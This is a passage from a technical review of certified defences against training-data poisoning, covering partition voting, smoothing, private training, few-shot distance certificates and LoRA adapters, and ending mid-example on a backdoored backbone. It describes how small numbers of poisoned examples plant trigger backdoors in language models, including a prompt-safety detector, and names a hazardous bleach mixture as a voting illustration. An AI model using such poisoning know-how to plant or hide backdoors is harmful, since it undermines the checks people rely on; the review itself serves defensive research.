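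The win over smoothing may be weak evidence about the proof methods. Sosnin and colleagues copied the other two curves from the original papers, which used different features. According to Levine and Feizi, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was below 60%, and its certified accuracy cannot be higher than that. Any classifier that was clearly better on clean data could therefore beat it at small budgets, even with fairly loose bounds.

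Partition voting takes far more computing time than AGT. Sosnin and colleagues estimate that its 3,000 models take about 20 hours, at 0.4 minutes each, while AGT takes a few seconds. Levine and Feizi's own figure for the label-only version is 0.16 minutes per model, or about eight hours in total, plus the time to learn the features. The models can train in parallel, but all 3,000 have to be stored and run for every prediction.

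AGT also certifies an ordinary classifier, whereas partition voting replaces it with an ensemble. Voting would work better here for someone who can choose the training method and has enough computing time.

### Why the features are no longer fixed when images can change

PCA finds the 32 directions in which the training images vary most and describes each image by its position along each one. It doesn't use the labels, so flipping them changes neither the directions nor the positions.

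If the attacker can change images, the PCA directions can change too. Suppose 100 images have two measurements each, with variances of 1 and 0.5, and PCA keeps only one direction, which is the first measurement. Adding a single image with values 0 and 20 raises the variance of the second measurement to about 4.4, so PCA now keeps that one instead. This changes the feature of every image, including clean and test images, so a certificate that allowed for only one altered feature vector would be wrong.

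The same problem affects SimCLR or any other backbone trained on the fine-tuning images. It also affects Levine and Feizi's label-only method, which sorts the images before assigning them to parts, since one added image would move every later image to a different part. A PCA or backbone computed from separate data avoids the problem because the attacker can't reach that data, but the proof must still account for the altered images' own feature vectors.

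Changing an image so that its features no longer match its label may have a similar effect on a learner to flipping the label, but Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof covers only flipped labels, because altering an image also changes the influences α_i. They suggest that their certificate also covers attacks on the images, because they consider the two changes equivalent.

### Noise on images, labels and test inputs together

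Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, extend smoothing to attackers who can change images as well as labels. Their certificates set separate limits on the number of corrupted training examples, the change to each image, the change to each label, and the change to the test input, which covers backdoor triggers. The attacker can replace examples but cannot add or remove any.

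Partition voting covers backdoors only partly. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the voting guarantee assumes the trigger would fail on a model trained on clean data. Rose and Oprea's certificate doesn't require this assumption, but it covers only triggers within the stated distance.

To train each model, the method draws a random sample of the training set, adds noise to the sampled images and, if needed, to their labels, and trains on the result. It also adds noise to the test input before the model classifies it. The final answer is the class with the highest average probability across the models.

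Sampling keeps most of the poisoned examples out of each model's training set, and noise hides some of the effect of those that remain. Suppose 300 of 60,000 images are poisoned and each model trains on a random sample of 100. About 39% of the models receive at least one poisoned image. If we have to assume the attacker controls all of their votes, the leading answer needs a lead of 79 percentage points, since each of these models can switch its vote from the leader to the runner-up.

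Now suppose the attacker can move each image by a total distance of at most 1, and the noise added to each pixel has standard deviation σ = 0.5. If a sample contains s poisoned images, the attack can change the probability of any answer by at most 2Φ(√s/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For one poisoned image, this limit is 68%, compared with 100% without noise. Averaged over all samples, the limit falls from 39% to 28%, and the required lead falls to 57 points. Rose and Oprea use sharper measures but combine them over samples in the same way.

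The benefit of noise shrinks quickly as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. On MNIST, noise gave much larger certificates than plain sampling when the attacker could move each image by a distance of 1, but almost no improvement at a distance of 2. Adding noise to labels helped only in two-class problems, probably because the label is the only thing a model can learn from in each example.

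For backdoors on the digits 1 and 7, Rose and Oprea certified an accuracy of more than 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned. The certified accuracy of an earlier method that adds noise without sampling had already fallen to zero. But a classifier that always answered "1" would be right about half the time under any attack, so the guarantee has little practical value at that level of poisoning.

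The method needs 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. It also allows a 0.1% chance of error because it estimates the vote from a finite number of models. Rose and Oprea do not mention pretrained features when describing their experiments. They suggest looking for closed-form solutions, like the one Rosenfeld and colleagues found for least squares, that would avoid training so many models.

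With a frozen backbone, each of those models would take little compute to train, but the backbone would have to process every noisy copy of every sampled image. Adding the noise to stored feature vectors would be faster. The certificate would then cover changes to the feature vectors up to some size, and converting that size into a limit on pixel changes requires a bound on the backbone's sensitivity.

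### Guarantees from private training

Differentially private training also limits the effect of poisoned examples. A training method is ε-private if changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so changing k examples changes it by at most e^(kε). Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use this property to bound how much an attacker can achieve. Suppose ε = 0.1 and training on clean data has a 95% chance of producing a model that classifies a certain photograph correctly. With five poisoned examples, that chance is still at least 0.95 × e^(−0.5), or about 58%. This bound stays above 50% for up to six poisoned examples. The guarantee is an average over the random noise in training, so any single trained model may still be wrong.

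The usual private training method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum at every step. Its privacy guarantee includes a small allowance δ, which weakens the limit to p′ ≥ e^(−ε)(p − δ), where p and p′ are the probabilities of the correct answer before and after poisoning. According to Rose and Oprea, Liu and colleagues extended Ma and colleagues' approach to individual predictions in 2023. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) improves on their results by calculating the smallest valid δ for every ε and using the pair that gives the best limit. It also combines private training with noise on the test input, which extends the guarantee to backdoors.

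Training fewer weights does not change ε directly, because ε depends on the noise relative to the clipping level and on how often training uses each example, but it should reduce how much the noise hurts accuracy. DP-SGD adds noise of the same size to every trained weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, while clipping limits each gradient's length however many weights there are. The noise vector is about 32 times as long as the noise on a single weight for the 1,026 weights of the ant-and-bee head, and about 3,300 times as long for all 11 million weights of ResNet-18. A small head could therefore keep a larger majority at the same ε, or tolerate more noise and reach a smaller ε. Neither the study by Ma and colleagues nor the 2026 work was designed to test this on poisoned data.

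## Few-shot classification with distances in a foundation model's feature space

When a task has only five or ten labelled examples per class, a classifier does not need a trained head. It can compare the test input's feature vector with those of the labelled examples, called support examples, and pick the class whose examples are closest. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) certifies a classifier of this kind. Its backbone is a foundation model, a large network pretrained for general use, and the method trains no weights.

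### Trimmed distances

Suppose there are C classes with K support examples each. For each class c, FCert measures the distance from the test input's feature vector to that of every support example in the class. It sorts the distances from smallest to largest, d_1 ≤ … ≤ d_K, discards the K′ smallest and the K′ largest, and averages the rest:

R_c = (d_{K′+1} + … + d_{K−K′}) / (K − 2K′)

The prediction is the class with the smallest R_c. K′ can be at most (K − 1)/2, rounded down. Wang and colleagues use this maximum by default, with squared Euclidean distance. With five examples per class, K′ is 2 and R_c is the median distance. With ten, K′ is 4 and R_c is the average of the two middle distances.

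ProtoNet, a standard few-shot method, instead averages the feature vectors in each class and measures the distance to that average. A single support example with an extreme feature vector can shift the average far, whereas FCert discards that example's distance.

### How far replaced examples can move a class

Suppose an attacker replaces n of the K examples in a class with anything at all. Of the i + n smallest original distances, at least i belong to examples that the attacker left alone. The new i-th smallest distance therefore cannot exceed the old d_{i+n}. By the same reasoning from the other end, it cannot fall below d_{i−n}. The averaged window moves by at most n places in either direction, which gives the highest and lowest possible values of R_c:

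U_c(n) = (d_{K′+1+n} + … + d_{K−K′+n}) / (K − 2K′)

L_c(n) = (d_{K′+1−n} + … + d_{K−K′−n}) / (K − 2K′)

Both formulas require n ≤ K′. With more replacements than that, at least one distance in the average is the attacker's own choice.

Wang and colleagues consider two kinds of budget. In an Individual Attack, the attacker may alter n examples in every class, and the predicted class ŷ is certified if U_ŷ(n) < L_c(n) for every other class c. In a Group Attack, the attacker may alter n examples in total across the support set. The attacker does best to divide these between the predicted class and one rival, so ŷ is certified if U_ŷ(a) < L_c(n − a) for every rival c and every a from 0 to n. The certified poisoning size is the largest n, up to K′, that meets the condition for the given attack.

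The attacker can change labels as well as inputs, but each class must still have K examples. Swapping the labels of an ant and a bee counts as two altered examples. With K = 5, flipping only one label would leave four examples in one class and six in the other, which the threat model rules out. Wang and colleagues consider this constraint realistic because the user decides how many examples each class gets.

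### Five bees and five ants

Suppose a photograph of a bee lies at distances 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 from the five support bees, and at 6, 7, 10, 11 and 12 from the five support ants. The medians are 5 and 10, so FCert predicts "bee".

| Examples altered in the class | Highest possible bee median | Lowest possible ant median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |

With one altered example in each class, the bee median is at most 6 and the ant median at least 7, so the answer is safe. With two in each class, the answer is no longer safe, because the bee median can rise to 9 and the ant median can fall to 6. The certified poisoning size is therefore one per class. If the budget is a total across both classes, the answer is safe against two altered examples, because the bee median stays below the ant median however they are divided (9 < 10 if both are bees, 6 < 7 if one is in each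 class, and 5 < 6 if both are ants).

The attack that succeeds with two replacements per class only needs copies of existing images. The attacker replaces the two nearest bees with copies of the farthest one, which makes the bee distances 5, 6, 9, 9 and 9. The attacker also replaces the two farthest ants with copies of the nearest one, which makes the ant distances 6, 6, 6, 7 and 10. With these distances, FCert predicts "ant".

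Wang and colleagues use this kind of copying to prove that the certified size is tight, meaning that some attack with one more altered example than the certificate allows changes the answer or produces a tie. The attack uses existing photographs, so the bound is not loosened by allowing for feature vectors that no real photograph could produce.

The proof does not cover predictions certified up to K′, where the formulas stop. With five examples per class, this gap makes no difference because three altered examples are a majority. Three copies of the test photograph labelled "ant" would bring the ant median down to zero. With ten per class, the median is the average of the two middle distances. Five altered examples leave one of those two genuine, so the outcome depends on how far apart feature vectors can be.

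### Why arbitrary replacement needs no clipping

Abstract gradient training has to clip gradients because a substituted example could otherwise push the weights any distance. In FCert, a substituted example contributes one number to a sorted list. Even an extreme value can only shift the window of values kept after trimming by one place, and the values in the window remain bounded by genuine distances. Trimming therefore limits the example's influence, as clipping does, but the threshold comes from the data, so there is no κ to choose.

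Intervals are unnecessary because there are no training steps over which uncertainty could build up. Altering one support example leaves all the other distances unchanged, so sorting the distances is enough to find the attacker's best move.

The certificate is larger when the backbone places examples of the right class close to the test input and examples of other classes farther away. In the bee illustration, two altered examples per class were too many because the farthest bee was farther from the test input than the nearest ant. If the classes overlap heavily, FCert will certify very little.

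### Results on photographs and text

Wang and colleagues tested FCert with the image backbones CLIP (OpenAI), pretrained on 400 million captioned images, and DINOv2 (Meta), pretrained on 142 million images. The photographs came from CUB200-2011 (bird species), CIFAR-FS (small pictures of everyday things) and tieredImageNet (part of ImageNet). Each trial drew C classes, with K support examples and one test photograph per class. C and K were both 5, 10 or 15, so twenty trials gave 100, 200 or 300 test photographs per setting.

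The comparison included partition voting, bagging and k nearest neighbours. Bagging takes a vote among classifiers, here 1,000, each trained on a random sample of the support set. In k nearest neighbours, the k support examples closest to the test input vote on its class. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had shown that this vote provides a certificate by itself.

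Without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as ProtoNet and a trained linear head. Under attack, it had the highest certified accuracy. This accuracy is guaranteed against all attacks, and it was higher than the accuracy ProtoNet and the linear head kept under one specific attack. In that attack, Wang and colleagues altered support images, giving some of them nearly the same feature vectors as the test image. The pattern was the same for newsgroup posts, with feature vectors from Google's PaLM-2 and from OpenAI's API.

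Training a two-layer head or fine-tuning the whole backbone gave about the same accuracy under attack as training a linear head, and full fine-tuning sometimes did badly because the model overfitted the few examples. FCert was also quick, taking about 8 milliseconds per test photograph on the bird dataset with CLIP, compared with 113 for the linear head and 297 for bagging.

In one attack on FCert, accuracy dropped sharply once more examples per class were altered than trimming can handle. With 15 classes of birds, 15 examples per class and K′ = 5, that limit is five. Accuracy was 98.0% on clean data and 94.0% with four altered examples in every class, but it fell to 53.6% with six and to zero with eight, which is a majority of each class.

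### Partition voting under a total budget

FCert's advantage over partition voting depends partly on how the attacker's budget is counted. Wang and colleagues used K parts for partition voting, and K equals the number of classes in all their settings. Even the smallest Individual Attack, which alters one example per class, could put an altered example in every part and corrupt every vote, so partition voting cannot certify any prediction against it. FCert compares the predicted class with one other class at a time, so altered examples in the remaining classes do not affect that comparison.

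A total budget removes this advantage. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) reran the methods on CLIP features, with five classes and ten examples per class, in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*. Each cell gives certified accuracy in per cent with zero, one and three altered examples in total. The last column shows their own method, LeFCert.

| Data | k nearest neighbours | Partition voting | FCert | LeFCert |
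|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 80, 76, 48 | 88, 86, 60 | 88, 84, 72 | 98, 98, 96 |
| tieredImageNet | 82, 76, 56 | 88, 82, 66 | 92, 88, 70 | 98, 96, 92 |
| CUB200-2011 | 86, 78, 46 | 94, 92, 66 | 96, 88, 66 | 96, 94, 84 |

With one altered example, partition voting did slightly better than FCert on two of the three datasets. With three altered examples, FCert was clearly ahead on CIFAR-FS, and the two methods did equally well on the bird dataset. Each figure is based on only 50 test photographs, so a single photograph changes it by two percentage points. With five altered examples, none of the four methods certified anything.

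A second test used 100 photographs per class but only one support set. FCert's certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS fell from 85% on clean data to 80%, 72%, 61% and 37% with one, two, three and four altered examples. On tieredImageNet it fell from 88% to 82%, 76%, 64% and 49%.

Lai and colleagues also classified scientific papers in the CiteSeer citation network, with a graph backbone. FCert classified 53% of papers correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 19% with three altered examples. The budget and the number of examples were the same as for the photographs, so the much weaker result presumably comes from classes that lie closer together in the feature space.

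### Using the class names

CLIP places images and text in the same feature space, so the phrase "a photo of a bee" also has a feature vector. LeFCert adds this to the score for each class:

S_c = P_c + λ Q_c D_c

P_c is the sum of the trimmed distances from the test photograph to the support examples, and D_c is the distance from the test photograph to the class name. Q_c is the trimmed average distance from the support examples to the class name, and λ (25 for images) sets the weight of the text. The classifier predicts the class with the lowest score. An attacker can change P_c and Q_c, within limits that follow from sorting the distances as before, but cannot change D_c.

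This explains much of the improvement in the table and suggests a missing baseline, like the untouched model for the retinal scans. CLIP can classify photographs by their distance to the class names alone, so there are no support examples to poison. Lai and colleagues describe its performance this way as limited, but do not include it among their baselines. If it classified 95% of the tieredImageNet photographs correctly (an invented figure), its accuracy would exceed LeFCert's guarantee when the attacker can alter two or more examples.

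Lai and colleagues also compute a collective certificate, in which the attacker must split the budget among the classes the same way for all test photographs. On tieredImageNet with four altered examples, this raised LeFCert's certified accuracy from 71% to 85%.

### Small changes to many examples

Trimming alone cannot help once the attacker controls half of a class, but a different certificate is possible if the attacker can change each image only slightly. Lai and colleagues add random noise to an image many times and average the resulting feature vectors. They rely on a bound from *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022), which used it to certify few-shot classifiers against small changes to their inputs. If every feature vector has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the image by a distance r moves the averaged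 feature vector by at most r√(2/(πσ²)).

With r = 0.1 and σ = 1, the limit is about 0.08. It holds for any backbone, so the method doesn't need the robust pretraining used on the retinal scans. Noise lowers accuracy, so one version of the method first cleans each noisy image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. On tieredImageNet, this version certified 62% of test photographs with five altered examples and 28% with nine. On CIFAR-FS, the figures were 24% and 2%. Ten trials on tieredImageNet took about an hour, compared with 5.5 seconds for ordinary LeFCert.

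The permitted change is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a total distance of 0.1 allows the attacker to change about 650 of the roughly 150,000 values in a tieredImageNet photograph by one grey level each. Nobody would notice this, but the guarantee does not cover many far larger changes that would also go unnoticed.

### More examples, other domains and other attacks

FCert's budget grows with the support set because K′ is always just under half of K, but the share of poisoned examples it can tolerate stays the same. If the attacker alters 10% of every class, the median distance can rise to about the 60th percentile of the genuine distances in the right class and fall to about the 40th percentile in a rival class. The distances at those percentiles depend on the backbone and the test input, and they hardly change whether a class has 50 examples or 5,000.

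*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* predicts that if the most data-efficient learner needs s clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than N/s poisoned examples out of N, up to a constant factor. For a fixed s, this limit grows in proportion to N. A good feature space may reduce s to about one example per class, which would explain why a support set of 50 can tolerate several poisoned examples.

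Extra examples also improve FCert's accuracy less than they would improve a trained head's. Suppose two bird species differ in only ten of 512 features. FCert's distance weights all 512 equally, however many birds are in the support set, while a linear head with enough data could learn near-zero weights for the other 502. Wang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy relative to a linear head, but they tested at most 15 examples per class.

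Features can also work poorly in a new domain. Wijaya and Babaei, in *The Few-Shot Unreliability of Molecular Foundation Models*, tested three pretrained models on nine molecular properties with 10 to 1,000 training examples. The frozen features gave worse predictions than Morgan fingerprints, a standard hand-designed description of molecules, at every training size, and the gap widened with more data. The models predicted numbers rather than classes, so the result does not directly apply to classification, but it makes it risky to assume that other domains have the tight clusters found in CLIP's features for photographs. Wijaya and Babaei partly remedy the problem by fitting a projection of the features to the training data, but this would let poisoned examples influence every distance.

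The reviewers who accepted the FCert paper for a security conference doubted that poisoning a few-shot support set is a realistic threat in general. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may have no access to a small set from a trusted source. A user with only 25 photographs can also inspect each one, which would catch a mislabelled photograph but not one with pixels subtly altered to change its feature vector. The certificate is therefore most useful for images downloaded from sources the user cannot vet.

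FCert also assumes that the attacker does not alter the test input, which excludes backdoor triggers. Wang and colleagues suggest combining it with a certificate for altered test inputs. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) provides one for CLIP, guaranteeing that changes to a test image within a certain radius cannot change which class prototype is closest. Its proof assumes fixed prototypes, so a combined guarantee would have to let the test image and the support examples vary at the same time. Neither certificate protects against a corrupted backbone, which could shift every distance and leave no outliers for FCert to trim.

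## Low-rank adapters in language models

Abstract gradient training (AGT) keeps a parameter interval, meaning a lower and upper limit, for every trained weight. Having few trained weights makes a LoRA adapter easier to handle this way, but two difficulties remain. The adapter multiplies two uncertain matrices together, and it often has many frozen layers between it and the output.

### Multiplying two uncertain matrices

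Training a LoRA adapter BA normally starts with B at zero and A at small random values, so the adapter has no effect at first. Because the gradient for A is proportional to B and the gradient for B is proportional to A, only B changes in the first step, whatever the labels are. From the second step on, both matrices change and both are uncertain.

The smallest adapter has one weight in each matrix. Suppose the prediction is w₀ + ba, where the frozen weight w₀ is 0.5 and training starts from b = 0 and a = 1. As in the earlier examples, every label is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the attacker can change five labels to 0 in each batch of 100.

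After one step, b lies in [0.045, 0.05] and a is still exactly 1. After two steps, b lies in [0.085, 0.0955] and a in about [1.0018, 1.0023], so their product lies between about 0.0852 and 0.0957. The table compares the adapter with training w₀ directly. Each cell gives the width of the computed interval for the prediction, with the true spread in brackets.

| Steps | Training w₀ directly | Training the adapter |
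|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 (0.0050) | 0.0050 (0.0050) |
| 2 | 0.0105 (0.0095) | 0.0106 (0.0096) |
| 5 | 0.031 (0.020) | 0.032 (0.021) |
| 10 | 0.080 (0.033) | 0.097 (0.036) |

Because b starts at zero, the product widens the adapter's interval by almost nothing in the first few steps. After ten steps, the interval is 22% wider than the single weight's, although the attacker's actual influence is only 12% larger.

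The problem is worse in a full-size adapter because each row of A adds up thousands of inputs. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs of size 1 and each weight in A is uncertain by 0.0001 either way. Each number that A outputs to B is then uncertain by about 0.4. Freezing A at its random starting values and training only B would remove this uncertainty, so each product would again have only one uncertain factor.

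### Passing through the frozen layers

A head's uncertainty goes directly into the scores, but an adapter in an early layer makes that layer's output uncertain even for clean examples, so every later layer receives an interval as input. If each later layer sums 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, as in the earlier example, the uncertainty grows tenfold per layer. In a 16-layer network, an uncertainty of 0.001 grows to 0.1 at the output if it starts after the fourteenth layer, and to a trillion if it starts after the first. Language models rescale their activations between layers, so the actual values could never get that large, but the interval would be too wide to be useful long before the output.

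Language models also contain operations that AGT's published networks do not. Attention layers multiply activations by other activations, so both factors are uncertain even when the layer's weights are all frozen. Normalization layers divide by the spread of the activations, and AdamW, a common optimizer for adapters, also uses division. Sosnin and colleagues leave interval division out of AGT because their networks don't need it, and they note that it causes trouble when the divisor's interval contains zero.

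A related method has the same problem with early layers. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest box of weights within which a model keeps a required accuracy on its old task, then force every update back into that box. The guarantee covers only the old task, but it holds whatever the new data contain, even if the whole dataset is poisoned. They warn that uncertainty in early layers contributes disproportionately to the output bounds, which can leave the weights in those layers almost unable to change. In their language-model experiments, they trained only a linear layer on frozen feature vectors.

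No published work appears to certify a LoRA adapter against poisoning with parameter intervals, but *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) describes a different kind of certificate for LoRA. Usama and Qadir ask developers to declare in advance which inputs an update should affect. They then compare the old and new models on a sample of other inputs and calculate a statistical limit on how many decisions changed. With ordinary LoRA updates, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were on the declared inputs. When training included a term that holds the model to its old decisions on other inputs, updates could be certified to have changed at most 5% of those decisions.

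That test evaluates one finished model and doesn't show what other training data would have produced. It could also miss a backdoor, because a trigger that rarely appears in ordinary traffic falls well within the permitted 5%.

### Stability and validity by voting

Ghitu and Wicker use partition voting instead of intervals, with one adapter for each part of the fine-tuning data. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The models vote on each token of the answer, and the winning token is added to the text that all of them use to predict the next one.

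Their two properties have these definitions, where k is the number of changes to the dataset:

Token i is stable if no dataset within k changes of D would produce a different token at that position.

Token i is valid with respect to a harmful sentence t₁, t₂, …, t_T if no dataset within k changes of D would make the model continue with tᵢ after the prompt and the tokens t₁ to tᵢ₋₁.

Under the second definition, the attacker is given the first part of the harmful sentence, and the question is whether the model would continue it. For a longer passage, Ghitu and Wicker use the smallest budget of any token. Stability requires this because a changed token gives the models different text to continue from. For validity, the choice is cautious. An attacker who wants the whole harmful sentence must win the vote at every position, so the largest budget would also be a sound limit. The smallest budget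 also covers answers that are only partly harmful.

Stability follows from the usual vote gap between the two leading tokens. For validity, they introduce a rule that counts how many votes the attacker must move to one particular token. The cheapest attack always takes votes from whichever token is leading. Suppose 20 models vote on how to continue the phrase "mix bleach with":

| Votes moved | water | cold | plenty | ammonia |
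|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

To make "ammonia" win, the attacker first takes three votes from "water", which brings it level with "cold", and then one from each. This takes five moves, and four are not enough. Making "cold" win takes only two, so the answer is stable against one changed example but valid against four. The two numbers differ because most votes are for water, with harmless differences in wording, and an attacker who wants "ammonia" to win has to overcome all of them.

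Validity takes more computation, because every model has to respond to each successive piece of the harmful sentence. Voting on five tokens at once cuts that computation to a fifth, but it can weaken the guarantee because models may word the same answer slightly differently. In tests of such phrase votes, later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that this was because the models had started giving stock refusals.

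### Five hundred models choosing a tool

The largest test concerns tool calls, in which a language model instructs another program to do something, such as make a bank transfer. The dataset had 50,000 examples covering 150 tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided it into 500 parts of 100 examples and trained a rank-8 adapter on each, with OLMo-2-1B-Instruct as the backbone. They tried adapters on all 16 layers and on only the last three.

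| | Adapters in all layers | Adapters in the last three | Untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median certified budget | 249 | 163 | – |
| Correct tool | 67% | 54% | 40% |
| Time per answer on one GPU | 150 seconds | roughly 25 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

A vote among 500 models can certify at most 250 changes, so a median of 249 means that in a typical case nearly all the models chose the same tool. Those 249 changes are 0.5% of the training data, compared with 0.33% for the last-three-layer version. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so 249 changes cover only 124 replacements.

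The test counted every other valid tool call as harmful. The attacker's easiest target is then usually the runner-up, in which case the new rule gives the same budget as the ordinary vote gap. The results show that voting can work at this scale, but they provide little evidence about the advantage of targeted counting.

Training fewer layers made answers up to 5.9 times faster, probably because all 500 models share the first 13 layers, which need to run only once. If every layer takes equally long, this sharing should make answers about 5.3 times faster. Running the models in parallel could bring the answer time back to about 0.3 seconds for either version, but would take far more hardware.

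### Why training fewer layers weakened the certificate

With parameter intervals, restricting adapters to the last three layers should help a great deal, because the uncertainty passes through at most two later layers. Here, with partition voting, the restriction cut the median certified budget by about a third. Partition voting assumes that one poisoned example lets the attacker fully control a model's vote, however many weights were trained. The budget therefore depends on how many models agree, and training fewer weights does not directly increase it.

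Ghitu and Wicker don't investigate why the models with fewer trained layers agreed less. The lower accuracy of these models suggests that they learned less from their 100 examples, and models that have only partly learned a task may well differ in what they have learned. Fixed features had the opposite effect in Levine and Feizi's experiments on photographs, because a linear head needed only a few dozen examples to do well. Freezing seems to help voting when the frozen part of the model already provides most of what the task needs.

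Agreement among the models also doesn't show that they are accurate. Five hundred copies of the untuned model, each giving its most likely answer, would always agree, so every prediction would have the maximum certified budget, but 60% would be wrong. The published results for the tuned models list budgets and accuracy separately. At least half of the answers have a budget of 249 or more and 67% are correct, so the results guarantee only that at least 17% are both.

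### Preference training

Ghitu and Wicker also certified models trained on human preferences. They took pairs of answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer. They split the data into 20 parts and trained a model with a rank-64 adapter on each part for 250 steps. A single model trained on all the data took 5,000 steps, so the 20 models together took no more training than the single model.

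The table gives the share of first tokens certified against one, five and nine changes in the whole dataset. The run-off column uses the two-round vote from *Run-Off Election*.

| Model | Stable, plain vote | Stable, run-off | Harmful token ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 95%, 70%, 46% | 100%, 96%, 62% | 100%, 99%, 55% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86%, 45%, 10% | 100%, 91%, 42% | 100%, 99%, 26% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 92%, 67%, 23% | 100%, 95%, 54% | 100%, 96%, 39% |

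First tokens matter because many attacks work by replacing the start of a refusal with the start of a compliant answer. At nine changes, run-off voting certified more first tokens as stable than targeted counting certified as valid, even though stability is the stronger property when the clean answer is harmless. Combining the two methods might work better than using either alone.

Guarantees for whole answers cover only a small number of tokens. With plain voting and one changed training example, about the first six tokens were stable on average. With nine changed examples, the average fell below one token. The harmful answer was ruled out for an average of 20 to 25 tokens with one change and 8 to 9 tokens with nine.

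A collective certificate, which assumes the attacker must use the same poisoned examples against a group of 100 prompts, gave much higher figures for validity. It certified between 93% and 99% of first tokens at nine changes. These figures are hard to reconcile with those for single prompts. For OLMo-1B, 17% of prompts already lack a certificate at seven changes, so their leading token has at most about 14 of the 20 votes. An attacker with nine changes controls nine models on every prompt. Nine votes for the harmful token win unless nine of the other eleven models agree on another token, so the attack should succeed on most of those prompts at once. Yet the collective certificate puts the loss at 1%. The published formula also restricts the attacker to models that already vote for the harmful token, which is the reverse of what the accompanying proof describes. This may be a misprint, but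 the collective figures need checking.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than DPO. Their evidence is weak, because the tool-calling and preference tests used different tasks and different numbers of parts, and 500 parts allow far larger budgets than 20.

Voting also worked against a real attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data, well beyond the certified range. The attack taught single models to mention a chosen subject whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Its success rate was as high as 49% for a single model but never exceeded 6% for the group. No certificate covers this result, and a stronger attack might do better.

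### How adapters behave under attack

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on poisoned data through experiments, without proving a guarantee. The experiments used BERT-large, an older language model, on six yes-or-no tasks. LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning, by up to 30% on two of the tasks. It coped worse with randomly flipped labels, and on some tasks the gap widened as more labels were flipped.

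One explanation for why low-rank adapters are harder to backdoor but more easily harmed by mislabelled examples is that they can change the model in fewer directions than full fine-tuning can. To plant a backdoor, an attacker must change how the model responds to triggered inputs without disturbing its answers to ordinary ones, which is easier when there are many directions to choose from. Mislabelled examples do most harm when they push the model in the same directions as the genuine ones, and this overlap is harder to avoid when there are few directions. The derivation assumes networks of infinite width.

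Tests with ranks from 4 to 512 supported the explanation. Higher ranks were more robust to flipped labels but more vulnerable to backdoors. However, the learning rate was ten times higher for low-rank adapters than for high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, the choice of optimizer similarly mattered more than rank. *SCOUT* (2025), a study of defences for fine-tuned language models, also found that full fine-tuning made models more susceptible to backdoors than LoRA did, although it raised accuracy on the classification tasks by an average of 6.3 points over LoRA.

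Adapters are still easy to attack despite their greater resistance. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters on a Qwen 2.5 1.5B backbone to detect malicious prompts, using 546 clean examples. Adding ten poisoned examples had almost no effect. With 25, a rank-16 adapter classified every malicious test prompt containing the trigger as harmless, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%. At rank 8, 25 poisoned examples gave a success rate of about 53%, which agrees with Liang and colleagues on the effect of rank. The larger Qwen 2.5 7B backbone was more vulnerable, with five poisoned examples giving a success rate of 58%.

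Certification by voting would be difficult with a dataset this small. Withstanding 25 added examples requires splitting the data into at least 51 parts, which would leave each adapter about 11 examples to learn from.

Lelle is mainly concerned with people who download adapters from public collections. They can't compute a poisoning certificate, because they have neither the training data nor control over the training, so they must look for signs of a backdoor in the finished adapter. One of Lelle's detectors measures how the adapter's answers change when various phrases precede the prompt. It separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. A second detector, based on statistics of the weights, was perfect on the 1.5B model but not much better than chance on the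 7B one.

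## When the backbone itself is poisoned

A fine-tuning certificate holds the backbone constant, so its proof can be correct even if whoever made the backbone controls the finished model's answers.

### A valid certificate for a compromised model

Suppose a backbone reduces each photograph to one number z, which is +1 for bees and −1 for ants. Its maker has added a hidden rule that also gives z = +1 to any photograph with a yellow square in the corner. The head has a single weight w and answers "bee" when wz is positive and "ant" when it is negative.

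An engineer trains the head for one step from w = 0, with a learning rate of 0.1 and labels of 1 for bees and −1 for ants. The batch has 100 clean photographs, and an attacker may flip up to five labels. Each correct label gives a gradient of −1 and each flipped label a gradient of 1, so the average gradient lies between −1 and −0.9. Abstract gradient training (AGT) bounds w between 0.09 and 0.1, so w is positive whichever labels the attacker flips.

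| Photograph | z | Range of wz | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1 | −0.1 to −0.09 | "ant" |
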